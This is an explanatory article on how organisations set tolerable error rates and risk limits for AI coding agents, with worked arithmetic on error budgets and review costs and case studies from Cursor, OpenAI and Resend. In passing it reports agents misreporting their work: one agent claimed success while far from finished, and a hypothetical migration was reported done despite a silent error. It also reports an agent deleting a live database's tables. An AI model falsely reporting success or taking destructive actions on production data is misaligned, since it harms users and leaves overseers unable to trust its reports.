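# Acceptable error rates and risk tolerance for AI agents in software development and deployment

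## Agents, errors and risk tolerance

In software work, an AI agent is a language model that works toward a goal by running commands and using other software tools. A developer describes a task in ordinary language, and the agent reads the code, edits it, runs it and reports back. Each command or tool call is an action. Some actions are wrong, as some of a human programmer's are, and an organisation that uses agents has to decide how much error it will tolerate and in which parts of its systems. Engineers have faced the same decision with reactors, aircraft and websites for decades, and most of the vocabulary for discussing it comes from them.

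Agents now do a large share of software work, though estimates of that share vary by source. On GitHub, a site where developers store and share code, more than 40% of the pull requests (proposed code changes submitted for checking) in September 2026 began with an agent's draft, up from 17% in March, according to GitHub's *Octoverse* (2026). That came to 110 million pull requests in a month, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026), which also notes that GitHub counted activity and did not assess quality. The share was lower across a million repositories of critical open-source code, where agents co-authored 10% of pull requests in May 2026, up from 2% the previous October, according to AI World's *AI agents are increasingly writing open source software code* (2026). In the survey behind DX's *AI-generated merged code holds steady at ~30%* (2026), developers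 at more than 500 organisations estimated that AI wrote about 30% of their merged code early in the year. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, the figure for May was over 80%, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026). A caution in Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* applies to all these shares, which can change a lot depending on what is counted, for instance whether scripts that somebody runs once and throws away are included.

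### The path of one change

Suppose an online shop wants to write to each customer in their preferred language. A developer asks an agent to add a "preferred language" field to the customer database.

The agent starts in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose contents the shop can throw away and from which the agent should not be able to affect anything else. This one holds a copy of the shop's code and a small database of invented customers. The agent might begin by listing the files. It then finds where the code describes a customer and writes a migration, a short script that changes the structure of a database. The script adds the empty field to every customer record and then fills it in. The agent tries the script on the invented customers, runs the shop's automated tests, fixes something that broke and runs the tests again. This may take fifty actions, including several mistakes that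 the agent corrects and that harm nobody outside the sandbox.

Once the tests pass, the agent opens a pull request. Automated checks run again, and a colleague or a second AI model may read the change. If no problems turn up, someone merges the change, which means adding it to the shared code that everyone on the team works from. Merging does not yet affect customers. The team next installs the merged code in staging, a copy of the live system used for final testing, where the migration runs on a database about as large and untidy as the real one. The team then deploys the change, which means putting it into production, the live system and data that real users depend on.

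Many companies deploy by staged rollout, releasing a change to a small share of users first and then to more if nothing goes wrong. Staged rollout is poorly suited to a migration because the shop has one customer database and the script alters all of it. The blast radius (how many systems, records or people one error can affect) is therefore every customer.

### Error, failure and harm

Suppose an older table already records the languages that 40,000 customers picked when they signed up, but the agent overlooks it and writes "English" for everybody. The tests pass because the invented customers in the sandbox all speak English, and the agent reports that the job is done. This is a silent error, which is a wrong result that the agent reports as a success and that no check flags.

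The consequences of the error depend on how far it gets. A reviewer who remembers the older table may catch it in the pull request. If nobody does, the wrong entries reach production, where they may have no effect because the shop has not yet written the program that reads the new field. A failure begins when the system misbehaves, here when the mailing program sends English letters to people who asked for Polish. Most of them will just throw the letter away. Harm means that someone loses something, as when a customer cannot read a recall notice and keeps using a faulty heater.

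Computer scientists who study dependability use nearly the same chain but shift the terms along by one. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues call the cause a fault, the resulting bad internal state an error, and the departure from correct service a failure. In their terms, the agent's oversight would be the fault and the 40,000 wrong entries the errors. They stress that many errors never lead to a failure. Another part of the system may compensate, the bad data may never be used, or something may overwrite it in time. They use the term "latent" for errors that are present but undetected, and the wrong languages are a fair example. An organisation that counts only failures would rate this migration as flawless until the mailing program goes live.

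An AI system may also harm communities that don't use it directly, as *Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of the AI Risk Management Framework from the US standards agency NIST, notes in its discussion of measuring risk. The heater recall would affect the shop's developers last, if at all.

### What can happen, how likely, how bad

Before it deploys, the shop has to think about things that have not gone wrong yet. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, reduce that job to three questions. What can happen? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? The answer takes the form of a list. Each line holds a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and its damage *x*, and the risk is the whole set of these triplets, R = {(s, p, x)}. For the migration the list might begin like this, with invented figures:

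| What can happen | How likely, per migration | How bad |
|---|---|---|
| The script fills in the wrong languages | 1 in 50 | $5,000 |
| The database stops responding while the script runs | 1 in 100 | $2,000 |
| The script deletes the customer records and their backups | 1 in 100,000 | $10 million |
| Something nobody has thought of | ? | ? |

The wrong languages and the deleted records each have an expected loss of $100 per migration, calculated as probability times damage. But the shop can absorb the $5,000 mistake repeatedly, while the $10 million one might close it. Kaplan and Garrick call "probability times consequence" a misleading definition of risk for this reason, since it equates a frequent nuisance with a rare catastrophe. They want whoever decides to look at the whole curve of possible losses and the chance of each, rather than treat its average as the risk.

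The bottom row also comes from Kaplan and Garrick. Critics of a well-known reactor safety study had objected that no list of scenarios is complete. Kaplan and Garrick reply that analysts can add an "other" category and estimate its probability as they would for any other category, starting from the evidence that nothing in it has happened yet. For agents, that evidence is probably weak because the models and the tools they can reach keep changing.

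Risk also depends on what the observer knows. Kaplan and Garrick describe a man in Los Angeles who did not know there was a rattlesnake in his mailbox and would have said that reaching in was perfectly safe. A developer who does not know that the sandbox contains a working password for the production database is in much the same position.

Even so, the simple product remains in wide use. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, score an agent's safety as one minus the product of the probability that it breaks a rule and the average severity when it does. They credit the formula to Kaplan and Garrick, although those two had reservations about it. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues share the concern and keep the safety score out of their overall reliability average, because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic damage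 the other 1% would look fine in an average.

### Risk tolerance and risk appetite

Kaplan and Garrick write that safeguards can make a risk as small as one likes, but never zero. Somebody therefore has to decide how much risk is acceptable. NIST defines risk tolerance as an organisation's "readiness to bear the risk in order to achieve its objectives". It prescribes no level because the right one depends on the context and the use. It does warn that trying to eliminate risk entirely can be counterproductive, because this takes people and money away from the risks that matter most. Where severe harm is happening or a catastrophe is possible, it says that development and deployment should stop until the organisation can manage the risk. For agents, risk tolerance can be defined more concretely as how much expected harm, and how bad a worst case, an organisation will accept for a given benefit.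 The table shows why the definition needs both expected harm and the worst case.

Risk appetite is a broader idea than risk tolerance. *Identifying and Estimating Cybersecurity Risk for Enterprise Risk Management* (Quinn, Ivy and colleagues, 2025) describes appetite as the types and amount of risk that senior leaders will accept in pursuit of their goals. Tolerance puts appetite into terms that a manager can measure. In one of the paper's examples, a retailer's appetite statement is that disruptions to customer-facing websites must be minimised. The matching tolerance allows regional managers outages of up to four hours, for no more than 5% of customers. Engineers can check an outage against the tolerance but not against the appetite statement, which sets no measurable limit.

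Another of their examples is closer to the problem of agents. A university tolerates the loss or theft of up to 10% of its students' laptops, but only if the laptops hold no sensitive university data. Without that condition, a 10% tolerance would be absurd. A software team might likewise accept many errors from an agent in a sandbox, provided that the sandbox really is isolated.

Companies that run large websites already work with explicit tolerances. *Embracing Risk*, a chapter from Google's book on keeping services running, gives the example of a service that receives 2.5 million requests a day and can fail 250 of them while still meeting its target of 99.99% success. Google uses targets like this to set an error budget, the amount of failure a service may have in a period before risky changes pause.

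### False positives and false negatives

One way to stay within a tolerance is to put a check between the agent and the database, a program that reads each command before it runs and blocks the dangerous ones. A crude version might block any command containing DROP TABLE, the instruction that deletes an entire table. If the agent then searches the shop's documentation for the words "DROP TABLE", the check produces a false positive by blocking a harmless search. Later the agent runs a script named update_customers that contains the same instruction. The check reads only the command, not the script's contents, so it lets the script run, which is a false negative. Avižienis and colleagues call these two errors false alarms and unsignaled failures in their description of error-detecting mechanisms in general.

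Suppose the agent runs 10,000 commands in a month, 20 of them dangerous. The check blocks 18 of the 20 and misses 2, so its false negative rate, the share of dangerous actions that it lets through, is 10%. It also blocks 499 of the 9,980 harmless commands, so its false positive rate, the share of harmless actions that it blocks, is 5%. It is easy to forget that these percentages are shares of very different totals. A developer who reviews the 517 blocked commands will find that only 18 are dangerous, and may well stop reading carefully after the first hundred. Overall accuracy is misleading here, because the check handles 95% of commands correctly, while one that never blocked anything would score 99.8%.

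### Why an agent has no single error rate

The error rate people often ask for before handing work to an agent depends on whether it is measured per action, per change or per month. Suppose an agent gets 1 action in 1,000 wrong without correcting it, needs 50 actions for a change and makes 200 changes a month. Its error rate per action is 0.1%. If errors are independent, the chance that a change contains at least one is 1 − 0.999^50, or about 4.9%. Over a month, the agent takes 10,000 actions and makes about ten errors, and a month with none would be very unlikely. If errors cluster, fewer changes are affected. For example, if all ten fell in one botched migration, the other 199 changes that month would be clean.

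An agent's error rate also varies by task, and an average hides this variation. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task several times and measured how consistently an agent succeeded or failed at it, using (2p − 1)² averaged over tasks, where *p* is the success rate on one task. An agent that always succeeds at 80 tasks out of 100 and always fails at the other 20 scores a perfect 1, while an agent that succeeds 80% of the time at every task scores 0.36. Both have a 20% error rate, but a team can learn to keep the first agent away from the 20 tasks it fails, whereas it has to check everything the second agent does. Across the 15 models Rabanser and colleagues tested, recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability.

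The tolerance for an error also depends on its severity, or how much harm it does. Google's chapter compares two faults in an app that stores contacts. One sometimes stops profile pictures from loading, and the other shows a user's private contacts to somebody else. Engineers would fix the picture fault promptly and leave the app running, but Google considers it appropriate to take the whole service down if private contacts leak. Avižienis and colleagues report that engineers generally sort failures into severity levels and set a maximum acceptable probability for each, so a system has several acceptable error rates rather than one.

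Finally, the harm an error does depends largely on whether someone notices it and can repair it. The revert rate, the share of merged changes that are later undone, excludes errors that nobody noticed or thought worth undoing. Reverting code also does not necessarily repair the data it changed. If the shop reverts its migration, 40,000 records may still contain "English", and they are easy to repair only because the older table survived. If the agent had deleted that table as a duplicate, the same one-line oversight would have destroyed the only record of what those customers chose.

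None of this shows whether an agent is worse than the person who would otherwise do the work. NIST recommends a human baseline for AI systems that replace or assist people, but acknowledges that one is hard to build because the systems carry out tasks differently from humans. Still, a team that has never counted how often its own developers get a migration wrong can't tell whether 4.9% is better or worse than their rate.

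## Why the same mistake costs less in a sandbox than in production

Suppose the shop's agent does delete the older language table, taking it for a duplicate, after writing "English" into 40,000 customer records. The script is the same wherever it runs, but its cost depends on the setting:

| | In the sandbox | In production |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it affects | The agent, and perhaps a developer waiting for it | 40,000 customers, and the staff who answer their complaints |
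| Whether anyone can undo it | Yes, by deleting the database and making a new one | Only with a backup from before the migration |
| How soon someone notices | Perhaps never, since the invented customers all speak English | Probably when customers start to complain |
| What repair costs | Seconds of computer time | Days of work, including sorting out what customers have changed since |
| Whether other systems have acted on the result | No, if the sandbox is isolated | Yes, the mailing program has sent English letters |

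The sandbox clearly has the advantage on four of the five counts. The exception is noticing the mistake, because production has the Polish-speaking customers who will eventually complain and the sandbox doesn't.

In February 2024, a human rather than an agent made this kind of mistake at Resend, a service that other companies' software uses to send email. Kinoshita (2024) reports in *Incident report for February 21st, 2024* that staff building a feature ran a migration command on a local machine, but the command pointed to the production database and deleted every table in it. The same command run against a local database would probably have taken a few minutes to fix, but in production it caused a 12-hour outage, even though somebody noticed within a minute. The first restoration took six hours and failed because the team had selected the wrong backup timestamp. They then doubled the database's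 memory and processor cores and restored an older backup, which took another five hours. Customers couldn't send email during the outage, and Resend lost the data from the last few minutes before the deletion.

Restoring the database also did nothing for the emails that should have gone out that day. A password-reset message that fails to send at six in the morning is no use at five in the afternoon. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026), a book-length review of research and practitioners' reports, treats such outside effects as a separate engineering problem. In one example, an agent opens a pull request and its process dies before recording that it did so. The scheduling program sees an unfinished job and starts another agent, which opens a second pull request for the same change. A better model would not help, because the process can still die between opening the pull request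 and recording it. Similarly, a mailing job at the shop that crashed after 10,000 letters and restarted from the top would send those letters twice. In a sandbox, deleting the environment removes both the effect and the record.

The same command can therefore be harmless or destructive depending on which database it runs against. Older versions of Prisma, a tool for managing databases, plan a migration using a disposable "shadow database", which the tool wipes at the start of every run without asking for confirmation. If someone enters the live database's address as the shadow database's address, planning a migration erases the live data, as Madden (2026) explains in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*. Madden writes for Prisma and is promoting a new version that has no shadow database, but at least one developer has reported this accident. In July 2026, a Claude Opus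 5 agent with access to a live database supplied it as the shadow database and deleted all 22 tables, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026). The developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content. The AI Incident Database also lists a report from the same month in which routine clean-up after a test emptied a live table of users because the project's test address pointed to production.

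### Cursor's browser

If errors in a sandbox do this little harm, a team may get more done by letting some of them through than by stopping for each one. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, tried this at an unusual scale in late 2025, when its engineer Wilson Lin began having agents write a web browser from scratch. In *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026), Lin says Cursor mainly wanted to see how large numbers of agents behave together and never meant the browser to be production software.

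In *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin describes several designs that failed before one worked. A single agent lost track of the job and repeatedly reported success when it was far from finished. Lin then gave a group of equal agents a shared file to coordinate through. They often failed to release their locks on the file, so 20 agents did about as much work as one to three would have, and they avoided difficult tasks. In the final design, planner agents divide up the project and hand out tasks, and worker agents each change their own copy of the code and report back. Lin had also tried an "integrator" to check everyone's work centrally for quality, but removed it because hundreds of workers had to wait for it.

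The final system ran for a week without human intervention and made about 10 million tool calls. At its peak, it had about 2,000 agents working at once and produced about 1,000 commits (saved changes to the code) an hour. That pace can't have been typical, because a full week of it would have produced 168,000 commits, and Willison reports nearly 30,000 for the whole project.

Lin's team once required every commit to be completely correct, which slowed the system badly. One typo, or one changed interface that other code still used in the old way, could halt everything. Agents left their own tasks to fix unrelated problems, and many tried to repair the same fault at once and got in each other's way. So the team let agents commit code with small errors and rely on other agents to fix them soon. Lin told Willison that these were things like syntax errors and interface changes, which usually disappeared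 after a few more commits. It helped that the browser is written in Rust, a language whose compiler rejects many kinds of mistakes.

Lin describes the resulting error rate as small and constant but gives no number. Lin writes that the experiment "may indicate" that an efficient system accepts some errors, provided there is a final "green" branch, a separate copy of the code in which an agent regularly takes a snapshot and fixes what is broken before release.

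The browser's release shows why such a branch matters. A critic at emsh.cat found that the published code did not compile and that Cursor had not named any version known to work. Willison noted in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that Cursor fixed the build soon afterwards.

### How many faults are open at once

Some arithmetic makes the trade-off clearer. Cursor's peak speed is real, but the other figures here are invented.

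Suppose each commit has a 2% chance of breaking something, independently of the others. The chance that none of 100 commits breaks anything is 0.98^100, or about 13%. At 1,000 commits an hour, 100 commits take six minutes.

Suppose next that all the agents stop whenever something breaks, and that each repair takes half an hour. A fault occurs on average once in 50 commits, or once every three minutes of work. The system would work for three minutes, wait for thirty, and make about 90 commits an hour instead of 1,000.

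If the other agents carry on during a repair, the system keeps its speed but always has some faults in it:

1,000 commits an hour × 2% faulty = 20 new faults an hour

20 faults an hour × 0.5 hours to repair = 10 faults open at any moment

This is an instance of Little's law, a result from the study of queues. The average number of items in a system equals their arrival rate multiplied by the average time each one stays. The total stays around ten whether the system has been running for a day or a month.

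If faults arrive in the shared code at random and ten are open on average, the chance of finding none at a given moment is e^−10, or about 1 in 22,000. Anyone who downloads the code will therefore almost certainly get a broken copy, and waiting for a clean one is impractical. A release branch solves this by freezing a copy of the code, so that someone can repair its ten or so faults without other agents adding more.

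The steady state also depends on the agents fixing faults as fast as new ones arrive. If they can fix only 15 an hour while 20 arrive, the backlog grows by 5 an hour, reaching 120 after a day and 840 after a week. Lin's statement that errors stayed steady is therefore the most important in Cursor's account, but it rests on the team's own observation, without published counts. A later run offers some indirect support, since the agents reorganised the whole codebase, left it badly broken, and got back to working code within a few days.

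None of these sums includes harm. Ten open faults in a browser that nobody relies on waste some computing time, but ten in the shop's live checkout would lose it sales until they were fixed, so a half-hour repair would seem slow.

### OpenAI's merge policy

OpenAI ran a similar experiment on something closer to a real product. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a team that started with an empty repository in August 2025 and wrote none of the code by hand. Five months later, OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had produced about a million lines, and the team had merged roughly 1,500 pull requests. Three engineers did most of this, averaging 3.5 pull requests each per day, and the team later grew to seven. *OpenAI's Framework for Shipping Code at 70 PRs/Week* (Tessl, 2026) reports that the rate had risen to 70 per engineer per week by June 2026, but it gives the earlier rate as 3.5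 per week, whereas OpenAI gives it as 3.5 per day.

At that speed the engineers could not read everything, and Lopopolo's team kept few checks that could block a merge. When a test failed intermittently, they often dealt with it in a later run rather than delay the change. Lopopolo argues that because agents produce far more than humans can attend to, "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". If an agent can fix a bad merge in ten minutes, holding fifty good ones for a day to catch it wastes more time than it saves.

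Lopopolo writes that the same policy "would be irresponsible" for a team with low output, which has less to gain from skipping the wait. The agents' ability to complete a feature depended heavily on the tools and structure the team had built into this one repository, and Lopopolo warns against assuming that it would transfer to other repositories without a similar investment. The team also does not know whether a codebase written entirely by agents will stay coherent over several years.

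In practice the policy was also stricter than its slogan. In an interview for Latent Space's *Extreme Harness Engineering for Token Billionaires*, Lopopolo said that most human review now happened after merging, but that the agents still waited for automated tests to pass before they merged. A person decided when to prepare a release, and someone had to approve a smoke test, a quick check that the main functions work, before the app went out to users. Cursor's proposed green branch and OpenAI's release step both put the strict check at about the point where code leaves the setting in which mistakes do less harm.

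Hundreds of OpenAI employees used the product, some of them daily, along with a few outside testers, so it was not a pure sandbox. It did break, and in the interview Lopopolo gives the example of an alert caused by a missing timeout, the limit on how long a program waits for a reply. The fix was to add the timeout and have Codex write into the project's documentation that every network call must have one. But faults still did little harm by production standards, because the users were mostly colleagues, the app had no strict availability targets, and the team could send out a corrected version.

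Böckeler (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, objects that OpenAI's measures are mostly about keeping the code tidy and maintainable, and that OpenAI doesn't explain how the team verified that the product did what it should. Böckeler, an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, also points out that OpenAI benefits if people believe AI can maintain software. The objection about verification is a little too strong, since Lopopolo does describe agents that start the app, reproduce a bug, fix it and film the result. But the article doesn't report how many faults reached users or how long they took to fix, so outsiders have no figures to check the team's first-hand judgement that "corrections are cheap".

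### Errors that outlast the sandbox

Cursor and OpenAI could both tolerate errors because most of the errors showed up without anyone looking for them. When code doesn't compile, the next agent that tries to build it finds out. *Between the Commits* (2026) examined a codebase written entirely by AI, in which Claude generated code on 105 occasions. On 15 of them (14.3%), it made an error, saw a test fail and fixed the error before committing. Only four of those errors were in the product code. Eight were in the tests, and in the other three cases the agent had changed the code correctly but not updated a test to match. None of these mistakes affected anyone outside the workspace. However, the method could only count errors that a test exposed, so it missed silent ones.

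Silent errors accumulate because no agent looks for them. If 1 in 20 of the faults in the earlier example is silent, one new silent fault arrives every hour. After a week there are 168, far more than the ten or so faults that everyone knows about. Silent faults pass every check, so they remain in the green branch and leave the sandbox with the code. Cursor's browser had errors of this sort, and Lin reports that agents wrote code that leaked memory or deadlocked, which a person would have noticed but the agents sometimes missed.

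An open fault can also last much longer than half an hour. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) examined 302,600 commits by AI tools in more than 6,000 public repositories, using programs that check code without running it. Depending on the tool, between 7.5% and 14.8% of commits introduced at least one problem, and 22.7% of the tracked problems were still there in the latest version. Most of the problems would never hurt a user, since 89.3% of them were "code smells", meaning code that works but is awkward to maintain. In one of the more serious cases, GitHub Copilot replaced a number in an Intel camera library with a named constant that it never defined, so the program crashed when it reached that line. A maintainer fixed it three weeks later.

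*Beyond the 'Diff'* (2026) describes another way a silent error can reach production, though it offers an argument rather than a measurement. Old software often contains ugly code, such as a delay or a seemingly redundant check, that somebody added to handle an undocumented quirk. An agent that removes this code may pass every test and still cause a failure in production months later, when the quirk recurs.

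In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) more directly tested the belief that other agents will fix what one agent leaves behind. They built 100 sequences of three maintenance tasks from the histories of 50 Python projects. They ran each later task twice, once starting from the human developers' code and once from the code the agent had produced on the earlier tasks. Agents solved 5.6 percentage points fewer tasks when they built on their own work. Two-thirds of the codebases carried over from the agents' earlier work already failed tests for earlier tasks, and only 1.9% of the tasks that started from a failing codebase ended with every test passing.

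When the inherited code passed all the earlier tests and the next task was still unsolved, agents did as well with agent-written code as with the developers' code (2.7 points better, 95% confidence interval −0.5 to 6.1). The trouble came from faults left in the code. Pan and colleagues hid the tests from the agents and did not ask them to repair earlier work, so these faults are more like silent errors than like Cursor's broken builds. The projects were also small, with a median of 1,744 lines. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that leftover errors resolve on their own.

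Agents may notice a problem, work around it and leave it for the next agent. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026) studied repositories whose written instructions for agents contained an outdated line, such as one that sent them to the wrong folder. In 133 runs the agent followed the outdated path, and in 130 of those it still found the right place, usually by searching. It then finished its task without correcting the file, so the next agent would be misdirected too. The study covers only three cases, and the tasks asked for a code fix rather than better documentation. A team can also ask agents to keep documentation current. OpenAI's team has a recurring agent that looks for outdated documents and proposes corrections.

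### Copied patterns and the Friday clean-up

The calculation of open faults treats each fault as separate, but agents copy the code around them. Lopopolo reports that Codex repeated whatever patterns it found in the repository, including poor ones, so the codebase drifted. If each fault leads to an average of half a new one before somebody repairs it, 20 faults an hour become 20 + 10 + 5 + ... = 40, and the number open at any moment doubles to 20. If each leads to one or more, the number of open faults keeps growing.

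Duplicate code also makes repair less reliable. *More Code, Less Reuse* (2026) found that agents often ignore an existing function and write another that does the same job with different code. A developer who later finds a bug in the original may fix it there and miss the duplicate. Reviewers seldom objected to such pull requests, so the duplicates built up unnoticed.

OpenAI's team at first dealt with the drift by hand, spending every Friday, a fifth of their working week, cleaning up what Lopopolo calls "AI slop". That is three days of work a week for three engineers and would be more than a full-time job for seven, so any fair estimate of the time corrections take has to include it. As output grew, Fridays were no longer enough, and the team automated the work. They wrote their preferences down as mechanical rules, such as using shared functions instead of writing new ones, and set background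 agents to look for violations and propose small fixes. Most of these take a person less than a minute to approve, according to Lopopolo, and by Tessl's account the agents use each approval or refusal to improve their next round. That probably makes clean-up quick again, but only for problems that someone has already spotted and written a rule about.

### What a sandbox lacks

Some mistakes cannot appear in a sandbox because they need real data or real traffic. According to Prisma's troubleshooting guide, a migration that adds a mandatory column can fail if the table already contains data, because the existing rows have no value for it. The same migration runs without error on an empty test database. Similarly, a script that rewrites 50 invented customers finishes almost instantly, but on a table with millions of rows it might block the shop's website for an hour while customers try to pay.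 Resend found out during an outage how long its database took to restore, and listed more frequent recovery tests among its improvements.

This is close to what Jarmak calls a "repair asymmetry". Jarmak describes the work around a coding agent as a chain in which each stage relies on the one before it. Measurements feed into grades, which determine which work goes forward. Later stages cover how the system contains and recovers from failures, what information reaches the agent, what human reviewers see and which agent receives the next job. A problem early in the chain passes forward easily because each later stage accepts what it receives, but correcting it from further along is difficult and sometimes impossible. Taking more samples doesn't help if the test tasks leave out the kind of work done in production, nor does adding judges if experts can't agree on what the grading rules mean.

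The asymmetry is about evidence rather than money. Jarmak gives no ratio between the cost of fixing a fault early and the cost of fixing it late, and presents the chain as a way to organise a large and uneven literature, not as an experimental finding. But the chain describes the shop's problem well. Every later check depended on the set of invented customers, which was the weak point. Running the migration a thousand more times on the same database would only produce more passes. It would be more useful to add a few invented customers who had chosen Polish and test which language they end up with.

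## Calculating how much error is acceptable

An organisation can set its limits on an agent's errors in six steps:

1. List the kinds of error the agent can make.
2. Grade each kind by how much harm it does and whether anyone can undo it.
3. Choose a unit in which to count errors.
4. Estimate what an error costs and what a check costs.
5. Set a limit for each grade.
6. Name the person who may change the limits.

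The online shop can serve as the example again, and its figures are still fictional.

### Kinds and grades of error

For the first step, the blog post *Agent Evals Need Incident Budgets, Not Just Accuracy* lists failures by where the work went wrong. An agent may misread the request, plan badly, rely on stale information, call the wrong tool, give the right tool the wrong input, break a rule, recover badly from a fault, or do the work correctly but describe it misleadingly. Each category points to a different repair. If the agent ran a migration on the live database by mistake, the shop needs to separate its database addresses. If the agent overlooked the older language table, it needs a better way to search the code.

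The post grades incidents separately, by the harm they do. Its top grade is for irreversible or external actions without proper authorisation. Below that come wrong actions with reversible effects, then tasks that fail safely with a clear notice to the user, and finally wasted steps. Other scales are finer, such as Anthropic's, which rates harm from 0 to 10. For the shop, four grades might look like this:

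| Grade | Example | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Harm that nobody can undo | The agent deletes the customer records and their backups | 1 in 1,000 per year, as a separate cap |
| Harm that the shop can repair | A bad release stops the checkout | 43.2 minutes in 30 days |
| A safe, reported failure | A migration stops without changing anything and the agent says so | 5% of changes |
| Waste | The agent runs the same search four times | None, apart from the computing bill |

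The top grade here doesn't depend on whether anyone authorised the action. If a script destroyed the only record of what customers chose, they would lose just as much whether or not a developer had approved it.

Some errors fit more than one grade. A leak of home addresses may cost the shop almost nothing and still do serious harm. *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), a course text for engineering students in Norway, scores injuries, pollution and financial damage separately and uses the most severe result. An error can also change grade over time, as the wrong languages do once the letters have been sent.

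### What to count

Google generally counts failed requests rather than minutes of downtime, because its services run in many places and are nearly always working somewhere. It acknowledges that some requests matter more than others. For example, a failed sign-up matters more than a failed automatic check for new email. For programs that process data in batches, it suggests counting records instead of requests.

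The choice of unit can hide an error completely. If the shop has 500,000 customers and the migration gives 40,000 of them the wrong language, 8% of the records are wrong. A 99.9% target would allow only 500 wrong records. The same error is one bad change in 200, or 0.5% of changes, and it adds no downtime because the website keeps running. The shop therefore needs at least two production limits, one for outages and one for wrong data.

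*Evaluation Blindness* (2026) proposes limiting the weighted count of failures per 1,000 requests. It sets the limit by how a company uses a model rather than by the model's benchmark score, and suggests a limit of 5 for customer-facing uses such as customer service chatbots. A weighted count is convenient for poor product recommendations, where several small failures may be about as bad as one larger one. It would be a bad way to treat deleted customer records, because no number of good recommendations makes up for them.

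### When a check pays for itself

Let *p* be the chance that a change contains an error, *d* the share of errors that a check catches, *C* the cost of an error that gets through, and *R* the cost of the check. Without the check, the expected loss is p × C. With it, the shop pays R and still loses p × (1 − d) × C on average from the errors the check misses. The check is worth doing when the second total is smaller:

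R + p × (1 − d) × C < p × C

which simplifies to

p × d × C > R

Suppose a 15-minute review costs $15 and catches half of all errors. If an error that gets through costs $500, review saves money when more than 6% of changes contain one. If the error costs $50,000, the threshold falls to 0.06%. At that threshold, a reviewer would read about 3,300 changes to catch one error, and those reviews would cost about as much as the error.

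The shop's agent leaves an uncorrected error in about 4.9% of its changes. If an error costs $500, a $15 review saves an average of $12.25 in error costs, so the shop loses about $2.75 per review. If an error costs $5,000, the same review saves an average of $122.50.

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a similar condition for software that reads financial documents, but assumes a fixed error rate after review. Review then pays only if *p* is higher than that remaining rate plus R/C. If 1% of reviewed changes still contain errors, regardless of their quality before review, the threshold for a $50,000 error is 1.03% instead of 0.06%. Some errors could remain because reviewers introduce mistakes of their own. The paper lists this among the complications its model omits, along with differences in reviewers' skill, errors that occur together,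 and delays while work waits for review.

The easiest value to overestimate is probably *d*. Jarmak argues that when the consequences of a missed defect feel remote, skimming becomes rational even for someone who means to be careful. A reviewer who finds one error in 3,300 changes will probably start to skim, and *d* will fall without anyone noticing. Jarmak also cites studies in which people engaged more with checking when it took less effort or when the consequences of an error were more obvious.

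A check may also raise false alarms that cost money to investigate. If it flags a share *f* of good changes and each false alarm costs *F*, the condition becomes

p × d × C > R + (1 − p) × f × F

With 5% false alarms at $100 each, the 6% threshold rises to 7.8%. The effect can be much larger when errors are rare. *The More the Better?* (2026) compared single AI agents with teams of agents at finding defects in financial memos. The teams usually caught more defects but also raised more false alarms. At the test's defect rate, a team had lower expected costs than a single agent once a missed defect cost at least 0.4 to 1.3 times as much as a false alarm. With defects in only 1% to 5% of entries, that break-even ratio was roughly 10 to 60 times higher. At 2%, some cheaper arrangement beat the team at every cost ratio tested, up to 200 to 1.

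AI reviewers seem to roughly follow the break-even rule when given the numbers. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested 540 separate Claude sessions that reviewed drafts written by AI. Their instructions listed 3 minutes as the time to look up one line and 10 hours as the time lost to a missed error. A full check of nine lines took 27 minutes, so it saved time on average when the error rate was above 27/600, or 4.5%. In 96% of the reviews, the agent checked either nothing or all nine lines, and the switch came between error rates of 2% and 5%. At 5%, 54% of the reviews covered every line, which took 27 minutes, compared with an expected loss of 30 minutes from checking nothing. The experiment used one model, but it suggests a risk for teams that guess how much time an error will take up and write that guess into a reviewer's instructions. A modest change in the guess could turn nearly all the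 checking on or off.

The rule also shows why cheap checks are valuable. An automated test that cost 15 cents and caught the same half of errors would lower the threshold for a $500 error from 6% to 0.06%. *The Checking Problem* (2026) argues that for regulated firms, the cost of checking may limit deployment more than the frequency of errors does. It recommends asking vendors whether a system can detect its own errors, rather than how accurate it is.

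Organisations also run out of people's time before they run out of money. Reviewing 200 changes a month takes 50 hours, but reviewing 1,000 takes 250, which is more than one person works in a month. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) therefore treats human attention as a budget separate from computing costs and expected losses, and lets each organisation decide how much weight to give each.

### Error budgets

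The break-even rule is used to decide whether to check a single change, while an error budget limits the total damage from all changes. At Google, product managers set a reliability target for a service each quarter, and a monitoring system measures its actual reliability. If the target is 99.999%, the error budget is 0.001% of requests, so a fault that causes 0.0002% of the quarter's requests to fail uses a fifth of the budget.

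A target of 99.9% over 30 days works out as follows:

30 × 24 × 60 = 43,200 minutes

43,200 × 0.1% = 43.2 minutes of allowed downtime

If each bad release takes the shop offline for 20 minutes, the 43.2-minute budget covers about two bad releases (43.2 / 20 = 2.16). That is 1.1% of releases if the shop makes 200 a month, but only 0.2% if it makes 1,000. Agents that work five times as fast therefore need a fifth of the error rate per change to keep the total harm the same. Alternatively, if the shop could undo a bad release in 4 minutes instead of 20, it could make 1,000 releases a month at the old error rate.

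Even 1.1% is too high for the shop to stay within its budget reliably. If bad releases happen at random and average 2.16 a month, three or more will occur in about 37% of months, exceeding the budget. To exceed it in only one month out of twenty, the shop would need to average about 0.8 bad releases a month, which is 0.4% of 200 releases or 0.08% of 1,000.

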